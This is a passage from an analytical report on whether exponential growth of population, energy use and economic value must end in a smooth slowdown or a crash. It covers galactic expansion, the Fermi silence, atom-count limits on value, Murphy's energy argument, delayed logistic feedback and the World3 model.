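Here t is the radius divided by the speed of the edge. When the civilization reaches the cage, t is 300 years, so the formula gives 3/300, or 1% a year. This equals the old growth rate, so growth can start to slow without a sudden drop. The civilization keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer. When t is 1,000 years, the rate is 0.3% a year and doubling takes about 260 years. When t is 10,000 years, the rate is 0.03% a year and doubling takes about 2,600 years.

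The speed of the edge cancels out of the formula, so these rates are the same for slow and fast ships. Once the settled region is wider than the Galaxy is thick, it can spread only sideways, and the rate falls further, to 2/t. Wiley estimates that an edge moving at 0.05c would reach this stage after about 10,000 years, when the growth rate would be 0.02%.

This second future does not require a crash, but it does require restraint in almost every system. When growth is 0.03% a year, new systems make up only 0.03% of the total each year, and most of the older ones must have stopped growing, which no physical law guarantees.

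The slowdown would at least be gradual, since growth would have to fall from 1% to 0.5% a year over the 300 years after the civilization reaches the light cage. By Jones's figures, human population growth halved much faster, from 2.2% a year in the early 1960s to 1.1% about 50 years later. But it slowed for other reasons, and one planet's experience may be a poor guide to thousands of separate societies.

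### Whether a crash would reach every colony

McInnes predicted that a civilization that does not slow down would crash as its density rises (premise 4), and that the survivors would lack the resources to undo the crash (premise 5).

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* agrees that even modest exponential growth soon reaches the highest physical limits. It objects that McInnes gives no clear reason why reaching them must cause a permanent collapse when growth could slow instead. It also points out that he assumes the colonies share an economy, so that they all collapse together.

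The idea that survivors would have too few resources has a further problem. Resources might run out in the old, crowded systems, but the cage contains only about 450,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars, so colonies at the edge would still have untouched stars next to them. For the collapse to be permanent, those colonies would have to fail too, or lose the ability to build ships and never regain it.

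McInnes himself described how a civilization could avoid a crash. Its population could grow exponentially in new colonies at the frontier and switch to logistic growth wherever resources ran short. He showed that such a civilization could fill the Galaxy in a few million years, though as a whole it would still grow no faster than its resources.

McInnes nevertheless doubted that the expansion would continue, because of a model Geoffrey Landis published in 1998. In Landis's model, each new colony has a fixed chance, for example one in three, of being the kind that founds further colonies, and the others never found any. If the chance is low enough, colonies that don't expand eventually surround all those that do, and settlement stops.

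Wiley tested two changes to this model. In one, colonies could die, which opened gaps in the surrounding shell. In the other, they could occasionally change their minds about expanding. When each colony had a one-in-three chance of expanding, settlement came to a halt in Landis's original version, but with either change it continued until it filled the simulated space. But if colonies die too quickly, the whole civilization can disappear before then. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* adds that stars drift past one another, so colonies would keep meeting new neighbours even after being surrounded.

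Wiley's main reply to McInnes is that trouble in one system could hardly spread to another. He uses the term "interstellar transportation bandwidth" for the number of people who can move between two systems in a given time. If it is low, an overcrowded system can't overwhelm its neighbours with migrants. Shipping resources home also makes little sense, because the resources people need weigh far more than the people do. Each system would then fail or survive on its own. Wiley compares this to Easter Island, whose collapse did not spread to other Polynesian islands.

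Wiley's worked example starts with Daedalus, a design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship. Its designers allowed twenty years to collect the rare helium fuel from Jupiter's atmosphere. Wiley assumes that a crewed version could carry 200 colonists, a number he takes from Orion, another design with a similar payload. One ship every twenty years, shared among four neighbouring systems, gives each system 50 colonists in that time.

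Wiley admits that this seems almost unbelievably low, and there are good reasons to agree. The Daedalus designers said that a larger operation could collect fuel faster. A bigger version of Orion could have carried several thousand people. A civilization that had settled dozens of systems would surely build more than one ship at a time.

But even a huge error in the example would not bring it close to what McInnes needs. To cancel growth of 1% a year in a population of 8 billion, 80 million people would have to leave every year. Wiley's ships carry an average of ten a year. If he underestimated their capacity a thousandfold, they would still carry only one emigrant for every 8,000 needed. Building more ships would help only if shipbuilding grew faster than the population.

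This weakens McInnes's argument because old systems can't pass their crowding on to new ones or relieve it by emigration. Each system would therefore have to stop growing when it reached its own limits, long before the civilization as a whole would need to expand faster than light. A colony of 200 people that grew by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,750 years and then face the same choices as Earth.

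Isolation is a weaker defence against other dangers. Wiley mentions destructive ideas, which could travel by radio, but sets them aside because they don't involve population or resources. An attack might need only a few ships. Wiley concedes that people who were computer programs could travel in much larger numbers, although each system could probably support more of them too.

Wiley estimates the chance of total collapse by multiplying together each society's chance of dying without founding another. If that chance is 90% for each of 50 societies, all of them would fail this way only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But this calculation is correct only if the failures are independent. Fifty colonies that inherited the same technology and attitude to growth might all make the same mistake, even if they never exchanged a ship. The chance that they all fail could then be far higher than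 0.5%.

Settlement still makes permanent collapse less likely, because neighbouring systems may survive when one fails. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* argues that even one self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate the Earth after a disaster. Expansion could also continue despite frequent failures, as long as settlements usually lasted long enough to found new ones. On this view, the danger is greatest while everyone still lives on one planet, whereas McInnes predicted that expansion leads to ruin.

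### What the silence of the sky can show

Nobody has detected another civilization, and some writers take this as evidence about how growth ends. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote an astronomer's 1975 calculation that a civilization whose frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. The Galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so these writers reason that if civilizations were common, at least one should have reached the Earth by now.

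Haqq-Misra and Baum answer that perhaps no intelligent civilization can sustain exponential growth or anything similarly fast, so those that tried have slowed down or collapsed. They call this the Sustainability Solution. If it is right, the silence is evidence only against civilizations that keep growing fast. Others may have grown slowly from the start, or collapsed and survived in smaller numbers.

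Haqq-Misra and Baum claim only that the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity must stop growing exponentially or collapse. They give three reasons why this conclusion is not certain. An asteroid or some other unrelated disaster might destroy civilization first. The limits might lie far beyond one planet, so that exponential growth would be safe until people had filled the solar system. And sustained growth might be possible even though nobody in the Galaxy has managed it.

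That modest claim is reasonable, but the silence doesn't show whether growth ends in a crash or a slowdown. The sky would look just as empty if every fast-growing civilization had collapsed, if every one had slowed down and survived quietly, or if intelligent life were extremely rare. How much the silence should raise someone's fear of collapse therefore depends mostly on how likely they already thought each explanation was.

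The Sustainability Solution also has trouble explaining the silence, because a civilization can spread without growing fast. A frontier moving at 0.05c would cross 100,000 light-years in two million years, and by then the civilization would be growing at about 0.0001% a year. The light cage limits the growth rate without limiting how far settlers can travel, so it can't by itself explain why nobody is here.

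Haqq-Misra and Baum assume that slow-growing civilizations would also spread slowly. A 1981 model by William Newman and Carl Sagan supports this assumption. In the model, a civilization with no population growth takes about 10 billion years to settle the Galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* argues that the model wrongly treats the stars as stationary. In the paper's scenario, ships are no faster than today's space probes and each settled system launches one every 10,000 years, but settlement is still complete within 100 million to a billion years because the stars carry their colonies around the Galaxy.

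It adds that people may found colonies for reasons other than crowding. Europeans first settled the Americas in small numbers, for various social and political reasons, once they had ships that could cross the ocean. The 1,000-year scenarios in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* also treat expansion and growth separately. In one, humanity's activities extend from Venus to Neptune, but its energy use is only about a third higher than today's.

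The Sustainability Solution therefore works only if practically every civilization in the Galaxy's history either grows slowly and chooses not to spread, or grows fast and collapses before it founds lasting colonies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that what might be true of one society at one time is true of all societies at all times. This objection is weaker if civilizations are rare, but their rarity would then already explain most of the silence.

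Wiley also objects to the evidence from Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San, a people of the Kalahari Desert, to show that intelligent people can live without rapid expansion. Wiley replies that the expanding societies of the West spread over the planet, often at the expense of peoples like the !Kung San. Western civilization colonized much of the Earth without burning out first, and natural selection might similarly favour expansion among the stars.

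This is a good argument about which societies settle empty land first. It is much less informative about what happens when the land runs out, because the societies that spread most widely have faced global limits for only a short time. In *Exponential Expansion*, the anthropologist Ben Finney finds the evidence mixed. Humanity's spread over the whole Earth supports the idea that our species will expand to the stars, but the fate of individual migrations gives reason to doubt it.

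Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested in 2022 that many civilizations suffer "asymptotic burnout", another way in which growth could silence them. According to Likavčan's summary in *The Grass of the Universe* (2025), such civilizations are on course for infinite population and energy use within a finite time. This is faster than exponential growth, which stays finite at any given date. A civilization may avoid such a crisis or recover from it, but the danger of collapse grows each time this happens.

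The human population once seemed to be on this kind of path. Von Hoerner noted that its growth rate had risen in proportion to its size for 2,000 years. If a population N grows by a × N² a year, where a is a constant, it becomes infinite after 1/(aN) years. With the figures for 1972, this gave 54 years, or the year 2026. A 1960 paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. But at the start of 2026, about 8 billion people were alive and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. This is only one case, but it shows that a population can leave such a path long before the predicted date and without a collapse.

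Haqq-Misra and Baum, who proposed the Sustainability Solution, think that a slow-growing civilization could still travel between the stars and send out small probes. Likavčan draws a stronger conclusion from their proposal. He suggests that intelligent species either destroy themselves before anyone could detect them or are too busy looking after their planets to do anything visible from afar.

A civilization might also spread without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Cowing, 2026) distinguishes "loud" expansion, which uses enormous power and gives off a lot of heat, from "quiet" expansion by small machines that leave only weak traces. If quiet expansion is common, an empty-looking sky does not even show that growth has stopped.

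Finding traces of an alien civilization would be more informative than finding none. Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend searching the solar system for alien probes, since objects 1 to 10 metres across could easily have escaped notice. They also suggest looking for the remains of what they call graveyard civilizations, which once filled a region and then collapsed. A working probe from a civilization that had lasted for millions of years would show that at least one had avoided permanent collapse. The ruins of many colonies, with none surviving, would be the first direct evidence that a civilization can lose all its colonies even when it has many separate ones.

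## Whether economic value can keep growing when energy and matter cannot

Even a civilization that spreads through the Galaxy can't increase its supplies of energy and matter exponentially for long. Its economy might still grow exponentially if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy and matter. Premise 2, that a fixed limit exists, would then be true of energy use and population but false of wealth.

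Economists measure growth by real gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Physical growth means more people, steel or power stations. Value can grow without any of these, for example when a chemist discovers a better medicine that weighs no more than the old one. Decoupling means that economic value grows faster than the use of energy and materials. It is relative if energy use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if it stays level or falls while the economy grows.

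An economy's growth rate is roughly the growth rate of its energy use plus the growth rate of the value it gets from each unit of energy. By Murphy's figures, world energy use has grown about 2% a year and value per unit of energy about 1%, so the world economy has grown about 3% a year. This pattern, in which the economy grows faster than its energy use, is called relative decoupling. Once energy use levels off, all growth has to come from value per unit of energy. Even 1% annual growth for 1,000 years would then require each unit of energy to yield about 21,000 times as much value as it does now.

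### Counting atoms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a 2009 blog post that the economy, too, must soon stop growing at its present rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes his calculation. Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. At that rate, it would double 667 times in 10,000 years and become about 10²⁰⁰ times larger.

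Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and about ten billion (10¹⁰) people live on Earth. If the economy grew by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, each atom would have to support 10²⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰ / 10⁷⁰, or 10¹⁴⁰, people at today's standard of living, or one person who was 10¹⁴⁰ times better off.

Hanson's growth rate was high, but a lower one only delays the problem. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. He calculated that the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Each atom in the Galaxy would then have to support about three economies the size of today's world economy.

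Karnofsky's count of atoms is high because he started from a high estimate of the Galaxy's mass and treated all of it as hydrogen, although most of it is dark matter, which is not made of atoms. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) estimate that ordinary matter makes up about 6.5% of the mass in and around the Galaxy, or roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. With a hundred times fewer atoms, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach one present world economy per atom about 230 years sooner. People also could not reach most of the Galaxy in 8,200 years. If they had only the 10⁵⁷ atoms of the solar system, the economy would reach that point in about 6,600 years.

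### Virtual worlds, photons and perfect years

Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, replied to Hanson on the blog Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". He asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever in simulations if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

Hanson answered with his count of atoms, and Caplan responded on Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe with one person and one excellent virtual reality machine. Anything the person thinks of happens in the virtual world. If this person finds virtual reality as good as the real thing, Caplan saw no reason to deny that their standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

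This example shows that a small amount of matter might provide a great deal of value, but not that value could keep growing, because someone who already has everything can't be 2% better off next year. If the machine can still be improved, further growth depends on how many times better it could get.

Hanson then tried to convey how good a life 10¹⁴⁰ times above subsistence would have to be. Suppose someone with barely enough to live on must choose between today's average living standard, about twenty times higher, and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that wins the 10¹⁴⁰-fold living standard only if every die shows a one. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, the safe offer raises it from 1 to about 4.5. The gamble adds 10⁷⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁹, or 10, on average, so this person should take it.

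Hardly anyone would, which suggests that no life could be that good. But the example depends on satisfaction rising without limit as income grows. If satisfaction levels off, measured income could in principle become enormous without anyone's life being unimaginably good. Further growth would then be worth almost nothing to the people whose incomes rose.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in a comment on Hanson's post. Many physicists think that any region of space can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, though nobody has proved this. If they are right and each state has a finite value, there is a limit to the value the region can hold. Ord pointed out that we still wouldn't know how high the limit is or how fast it rises as the region gets bigger. For example, a mind a million times larger than another might have far more than a million times its welfare.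 Ord added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, suggested in *Staving off the Cosmic Malthus* (2009) that Hanson was counting the wrong thing, because an advanced civilization might turn atoms into light and store information, or even minds, in the photons. He estimated that a photon could hold 10³⁰ bits, because it can have so many different frequencies, and that the Sun's matter could then store 10⁹⁷ bits. That would be 10⁴⁰ bits for every atom in the solar system. If value rose in proportion to storage, this storage would allow another 4,600 years of growth at 2% a year.

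The estimate seems to contain a mistake. A photon that can have any one of 10³⁰ frequencies stores only about 100 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one possibility among 10³⁰. With this correction, the extra time falls to about 1,400 years. The scheme also requires breaking up protons efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. Szabo claimed only that the scheme would delay the limit, since physics also restricts how fast a civilization could process the stored information.

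Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answered readers who thought creativity could raise the quality of life without limit. He asked them to suppose, implausibly, that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A "perfect year" would consist entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the Galaxy were a person having a perfect year, 2% annual growth would reach that level of value in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this changes the date by only about 115 years.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each atom would then need to have a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

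Karnofsky assumed that growth is genuine, meaning that each year contains 2% more of whatever makes output valuable. He conceded that a new kind of experience might be worth that much and wrote that his argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof". But he saw no positive reason to expect 2% growth for 10,000 years, since the trend is only a couple of centuries old.

### What the atom count proves

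The count proves that if each unit of something needs at least one atom, the number of units can't grow at 2% a year for much more than 8,000 years. This limit applies to human bodies and, unless something like Szabo's scheme works, to computers. The count doesn't prove that value has the same limit, because it doesn't set a maximum value per atom.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value has a limit. In their view, value matters to decisions only when someone can compare one outcome with another. If the reachable universe can be in only finitely many states, the best state is a finite number of steps better than the worst. This is a good reply to Ord's suggestion of infinite value if current physics is roughly right.

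But it does not refute Ord's other point, because the finite limit might be absurdly high. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that a sphere the width of the Galaxy could store 10¹³⁴ bits, which gives 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ possible states. An economy growing by 2% a year would need about 10¹³⁵ years to grow by that factor.

To get a limit that matters sooner, they have to assume how much each person can produce. They imagine turning all the mass of the Galaxy into about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people who each produce a million dollars a year. Over 100,000 years, that is a return of only 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%.

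From this they conclude that long-run growth can be no faster than the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. The conclusion follows if each kilogram of matter has some maximum value. Caplan would deny this premise, and the physics of information doesn't establish a maximum low enough to matter.

Still, even a huge increase in the maximum value per atom would not extend 2% growth for long, because growth is exponential. If the maximum were 10³⁰ times higher, 2% growth could continue for only about 3,500 more years. For it to last 100,000 years, an average atom would have to support about 10⁷⁹⁰ economies the size of today's world economy. We know of nothing that suggests this is possible, so it is reasonable to expect growth to slow long before then.

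### Murphy's argument from level energy use

Atom counts concern the next several thousand years. Murphy argues that economic growth would end much sooner, perhaps within a century after energy use stops growing. He first set out the argument as a dinner conversation with an economist, which Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012) reprinted. The later version in *Limits to economic growth* has three steps:

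1. Energy use and other physical activity stop growing.
2. People can't live without food, energy and materials, so the share of spending that goes on them can't fall below some minimum.
3. The physical part of the economy therefore limits the size of the rest, and the whole economy stops growing.

The first step holds for an economy confined to Earth, because of the heat limit. In Murphy's example, physical goods make up half the economy when they stop growing. If the economy then kept growing tenfold every century, their share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would eventually be almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, since one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price.

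If the physical part has a fixed value, the largest possible economy is that value divided by the minimum share. This table uses Murphy's starting share of 50% and his growth rate of 2.3%:

| Minimum share for physical goods | Largest possible economy, compared with its size when physical growth stops | Years of growth until then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times | 30 |
| 5% | 10 times | 100 |
| 1% | 50 times | 170 |
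| 0.01% | 5,000 times | 370 |

Murphy's example uses a minimum of 25%, which he calls arbitrary. A far lower minimum would delay the end of growth by only a few centuries.

Efficiency could help for a while. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their electricity into motion and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects most uses of energy to improve by much less than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold improvement would last only about 210 years at the historical rate of 1.1% a year.

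### Whether necessities limit the rest of the economy

In his second step, Murphy assumes that necessities must stay expensive. But water, which nobody can live without, costs very little where it is plentiful, because price depends on scarcity as well as need. If energy use levelled off far above what people needed for a comfortable life, energy might make up a tiny share of their spending. Anyone who tried to buy the whole energy supply would also face laws against monopoly and competition from people with their own solar panels.

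History partly supports the economists. People in rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their great-grandparents did, though they don't eat less. But food production grew enormously over that time, so it is less clear what would happen to prices if supply stayed level while incomes rose for centuries.

The third step has a more serious flaw, because a minimum share of spending doesn't by itself stop growth. Suppose the supply of energy is fixed and people always spend 10% of their income on it. If the output of everything else grows by 2% a year, the price of energy rises with incomes. People get the same amount of energy and ever more of everything else, and the economy as a whole grows by 1.8% a year. Murphy's calculation rules this out by treating the value of the physical part as fixed.

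The outcome depends on how readily people can replace energy with other things when it becomes relatively expensive. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. The next table applies a standard economic formula to a fixed energy supply that starts at 10% of spending, while all other output grows by 2% a year:

| Elasticity of substitution | Energy's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
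|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | Falls towards zero | Rises towards 2% a year |
| 1 | Stays at 10% | Stays at 1.8% a year |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero, and the economy never exceeds 10 times its starting size |

Murphy is right that growth stops in the last row, but it stops because energy takes up nearly all spending, not because energy's share can't shrink further, as he argues. Energy would already take half of all spending after about 110 years, when the economy was five times its starting size.

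Hanson's more general summary of the argument, in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, is that exponential growth fails if any small but necessary part of the economy doesn't grow, or if some people place no value on the things that do. Murphy had remarked in the dinner conversation that many people would prefer "the smell of real flowers" to a simulation. The strength of this argument depends on whether the necessary part is scarce, because a fixed supply of flowers need not hold back an economy that has more than enough of them.

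Even if energy were plentiful, the rest of the economy would have to keep improving for growth to continue. People have only 24 hours a day to enjoy films, lessons and medical care, so growth per person would eventually have to come almost entirely from better quality. Murphy's argument, like the atom count, therefore depends on how much quality can improve, which is unsettled.

### The evidence on decoupling

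Over the past century, the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen steadily, but total energy use has kept rising. Murphy cites a study which found that much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. He also cites research suggesting that people respond to more efficient technology by using more energy. Vaclav Smil, an environmental scientist, makes the same point in *Growth* (2019), noting that better steam engines led people to burn more coal and that more efficient car engines went into heavier cars.

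The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a review of Smil's book, replies that demand for material goods eventually levels off. It cites a study of 100 important resources, including water, cropland and petroleum, which found that US consumption of more than a third had peaked. The United States and much of the European Union had also cut their greenhouse gas emissions for a decade or more, even counting emissions from making the goods they import. Worldwide, pasture area has shrunk since 2000 while beef production has risen.

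These cases show that absolute decoupling is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole economy can grow for centuries on a constant supply of energy. Emissions can fall because a country replaces coal with gas or wind, without using less energy. Cattle farming can spare land by using more fertilizer and feed. Nearly two-thirds of the resources in the American study had not peaked, and world resource use was still growing. According to the review, use of a resource may also rise again after a peak.

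It projects that world demand for most important resources will peak and decline towards the end of this century, as population growth ends, rich economies slow down and technology improves. This would be absolute decoupling only if the economy kept growing. If resource use and income both levelled off, society would have avoided the limits, but this would not show that economic value can grow without using more resources.

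### What might follow fast growth

Hanson expects economic growth to continue slowly while income per person falls. He argues, as quoted in Econlib (2009), that if enough people are free to choose how many children to have, natural selection will eventually favour those with a heritable inclination to have enough children to double their numbers at least once a century. If the economy doubles less often than that, income per person falls until people can't afford more children, a level he calls subsistence.

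An economy that doubles once a century grows only 0.69% a year. If a civilization's economy grew only as fast as the space it settled, its growth would fall below this rate after about 430 years of expansion at a steady speed. Hanson predicts a version of Malthus's outcome, in which a large population lives near the limit of its resources but doesn't crash. His prediction depends on high fertility being inherited strongly enough to outweigh cultural change, and on no government restricting births.

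Caplan agrees with Hanson about flesh-and-blood people but finds the prospect much less grim. Population and income have risen together so far, and the point at which more people make everyone poorer may be a long way off. A family that had fewer children could invest the savings for them, and its descendants would be outnumbered but needn't die out. One reader objected that the poorer majority might vote to share out this wealth. Caplan also points out that children could become very expensive while entertainment, art and science became very cheap, so someone at "subsistence" could live in luxury by having one fewer child.

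Karnofsky describes three possible futures. In stagnation, growth slows until the economy reaches its maximum size. In an explosion, growth first speeds up, perhaps because advanced AI or copies of human minds do most of the work. In collapse, a global catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic sets civilization back so far that it never regains today's level of growth. Because growth has accelerated over the long run of history, Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of the three.

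Explosive growth would only reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would exceed one of today's world economies per atom within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20 years. After that, growth would have to slow or collapse, like any other growth. Reaching the limits faster would leave people less time to respond, which makes premise 3 (that growth does not slow before it reaches the limit) more worrying.

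The collapse Karnofsky describes also differs from the one in the argument from growth. He doesn't claim that reaching a limit causes the catastrophe, and he notes that the historical trend doesn't suggest a catastrophe. He defines collapse by the growth rate, so a society that rebuilt everything it had lost but then grew slowly would still count as collapsed, even though it would have recovered by this report's definition of permanent collapse.

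A reply to Karnofsky proposes a fourth future, the "simmer scenario", in which growth slows to between 0.2 and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, roughly the time light takes to reach the nearest other galaxy. People then settle other galaxies, and the economy grows with the volume of space they occupy. At 0.2%, the economy would double about every 350 years, so life would still change noticeably over the centuries.

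Over 25,000 years, growth of 0.2% a year makes the economy about 5 × 10²¹ times larger, while growth of 0.5% makes it about 10⁵⁴ times larger. Both multiples are below Karnofsky's 3 × 10⁷⁰, but only the lower rate looks easy to reconcile with physics.

At 0.2% growth a year, the Sun's output would be enough for about 15,000 years, even if people never got more value from each unit of energy than they do today. If settlers then spread at a twentieth of the speed of light, they would reach about 2 million stars by the end of the 25,000 years. The economy would by then need roughly 140 times as much energy as those stars give off. To make up the difference, people would have to get 140 times as much value from each unit of energy, an improvement of only about 0.02% a year over the 25,000 years.

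Karnofsky's objection also applies to the upper end of the scenario. If people turned the entire mass of the Galaxy into 4 × 10⁴⁰ human beings, as Sandberg and Manheim imagine, each would have to produce about 35 trillion times as much as the whole world does now. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but believing it requires the same faith in unlimited value as believing in 2% growth for 8,000 years. Growth in the simmer scenario must also slow to a fraction of today's rate and, once people reach other galaxies, its percentage rate must keep falling towards zero.

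## What decides between a smooth slowdown and a crash

Population and energy use can't grow at a constant percentage for long, and economic value probably can't either. Premise 4 is the further claim that a civilization crashes when it reaches the limit. Whether it crashes depends largely on how late people feel the effects of crowding and how much they damage the carrying capacity while they are above it.

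### Feedback that arrives late

In logistic growth, crowding slows growth immediately, so the population never overshoots its limit. In reality, this feedback usually takes longer. Children born today won't need jobs and houses for about twenty years, and a polluted river may poison people long after the factory opened.

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay to the logistic equation in 1948:

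growth per year = r × N(t) × (1 − N(t − T)/K)

T is the delay in years. Growth now depends on how crowded the environment was T years ago, so a population that reaches K keeps growing for another T years. *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the equation has no closed-form solution, but its behaviour near K is easy to work out. Let x be the fraction by which the population exceeds K, with a negative x if it is below. Then, approximately,

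yearly change in x = −r × x(t − T)

The population is always correcting the gap of T years ago. To approach K smoothly, the gap must shrink at some steady rate s. It was then e^(sT) times larger T years ago, so s = r × e^(sT). Multiplying both sides by T and rearranging gives

rT = sT × e^(−sT)

The right-hand side can't exceed 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of s. If rT is larger than that, the population can't approach its limit smoothly, so it overshoots.

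The swings above and below K fade as long as rT is below π/2, or about 1.57. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) also derives this threshold. At the threshold, each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late and is just strong enough to keep the swing going. Above it, the population settles into a lasting cycle, a result that *Bifurcation of Periodic Delay Differential Equations at Points of 1:4 Resonance* (2010) describes as well known.

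The following table comes from solving Hutchinson's equation numerically for a population that starts far below K:

| Growth rate and delay | rT | Highest point | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10 years | 0.2 | K | It levels off without overshooting |
| 2%, 30 years | 0.6 | 3% above K | It dips less than 1% below K and settles |
| 15%, 15 years | 2.25 | 3.7 times K | It falls to 1.4% of K within 25 years, recovers, and repeats the cycle about every 72 years |

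The middle case is an overshoot that hardly anyone would call a crash. In the last case, more than 99% of the population disappears. No human population grows by 15% a year, but AI's electricity demand has recently grown at that rate.

Slow growth with quick feedback tends to level off because little can change before the feedback arrives. A population growing at 2% a year can increase by at most 22% in ten years. At 15%, it could grow ninefold in fifteen years. The slower the growth, the longer the delay a population can tolerate:

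| Growth rate | Overshoot begins if the delay exceeds | Lasting cycles begin if the delay exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 years | 157 years |
| 2% | 18 years | 79 years |
| 7% | 5 years | 22 years |
| 15% | 2.5 years | 10 years |

These thresholds are reassuring for a civilization that grows by 1 or 2% a year, but they depend on the optimistic assumption in logistic growth that the growth rate starts to fall long before the limit and has already halved when the population reaches half of K. Suppose instead that a growth rate of 2% has fallen only to 1.85% by then, and drops sharply later. With a suitable formula for this late slowdown and the same 30-year delay, the population peaks about 40% above K, falls to about a third of K, and repeats the cycle. Premise 3, that growth does not slow before the population reaches the limit, therefore makes premise 4 more plausible.

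*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) presents a simple model of a finite planet in which the population always settles at a stable level. According to the paper, this result requires growth to respond instantly to waste, and delays might make that level unstable.

Delay alone can't make a collapse permanent in Hutchinson's equation. The carrying capacity stays intact during the crash, so the survivors always grow back. If the carrying capacity were 8 billion people, the population in the 15% case would fall to about 110 million at its lowest point. An overshoot that damages the environment is more dangerous.

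### Overshoot that damages the carrying capacity

When too many animals graze a pasture, they strip the grass, and the soil then washes away. Overfishing removes fish that would have bred. Climate change can do similar damage on a larger scale. In the University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank gives the example of rain no longer falling in the American Midwest, which would leave farmers there unable to grow food and cause the population to shrink.

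A population that exceeds its carrying capacity has further to fall if that capacity is shrinking too. If an island can support 100 people but has 130, it must lose 30 people if the environment stays intact. But suppose that in the time the population falls by three, the excess people destroy soil that could have fed two. Each loss of three people then closes the gap by only one, so the island loses 90 people before the population and the carrying capacity meet at 40. If the island had 50 people before its growth began, it ends up with fewer than it started with.

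In general,

total loss = overshoot / (1 − q)

where q is the carrying capacity destroyed for each person lost. If q is one third, the island ends with 85 people. If q is above about 0.77, nobody is left. The size of the overshoot therefore matters less than how fast the damage proceeds compared with the decline in population. A gentle decline can even be worse than a quick one, because more people go on damaging the land for longer.

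Whether the carrying capacity recovers depends on what people have used up. Fish, forests and grass regrow, within limits. For example, if a fishing ground can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish and a small stock grows by 20% a year, a stock that follows the logistic equation regrows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 50 tonnes a year. A fleet could catch that much every year forever. If it starts with a full stock of 1,000 tonnes and catches 60 tonnes a year, the stock falls to 100 tonnes after about 49 years, and two more years of fishing wipe it out. But if the fleet stops at 100 tonnes, the stock recovers to 500 tonnes in about 11 years.

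For a stock that regrows, the remedy is to reduce use in time. Oil and metal ores don't regrow on any useful timescale, and soil often takes centuries to form. Using such a stock more slowly only postpones its end, though people can recycle metals. A society that depends on oil needs a substitute before the oil becomes too scarce, and enough industry left to build it.

### The World3 model

The most famous attempt to combine growth, delay and damage in one model is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, commissioned it. Their computer model, World3, follows population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) describes World3 as having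 12 main variables, which influence one another through feedback loops and delays.

Two loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more output, and people invest some of it in building more factories. The limits come from other parts of the model, such as the amount of farmland. Several effects are slow; in the standard settings, for example, pollution takes 20 years to cause damage.

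In the "business as usual" run, people keep growing the economy without changing their habits. Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to limits to growth* that industry uses the best resources first, so it has to devote more and more of its capital to extracting the rest. That leaves less for farming, health care and new factories. Industrial output falls first, then food production, and finally population.

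A second run of the model starts with twice the resources. Industry grows for longer and releases more pollution, which harms people's health and reduces harvests, so the collapse still happens, but pollution causes it. A main finding for Meadows and her colleagues was that removing one limit lets growth continue until it meets another.

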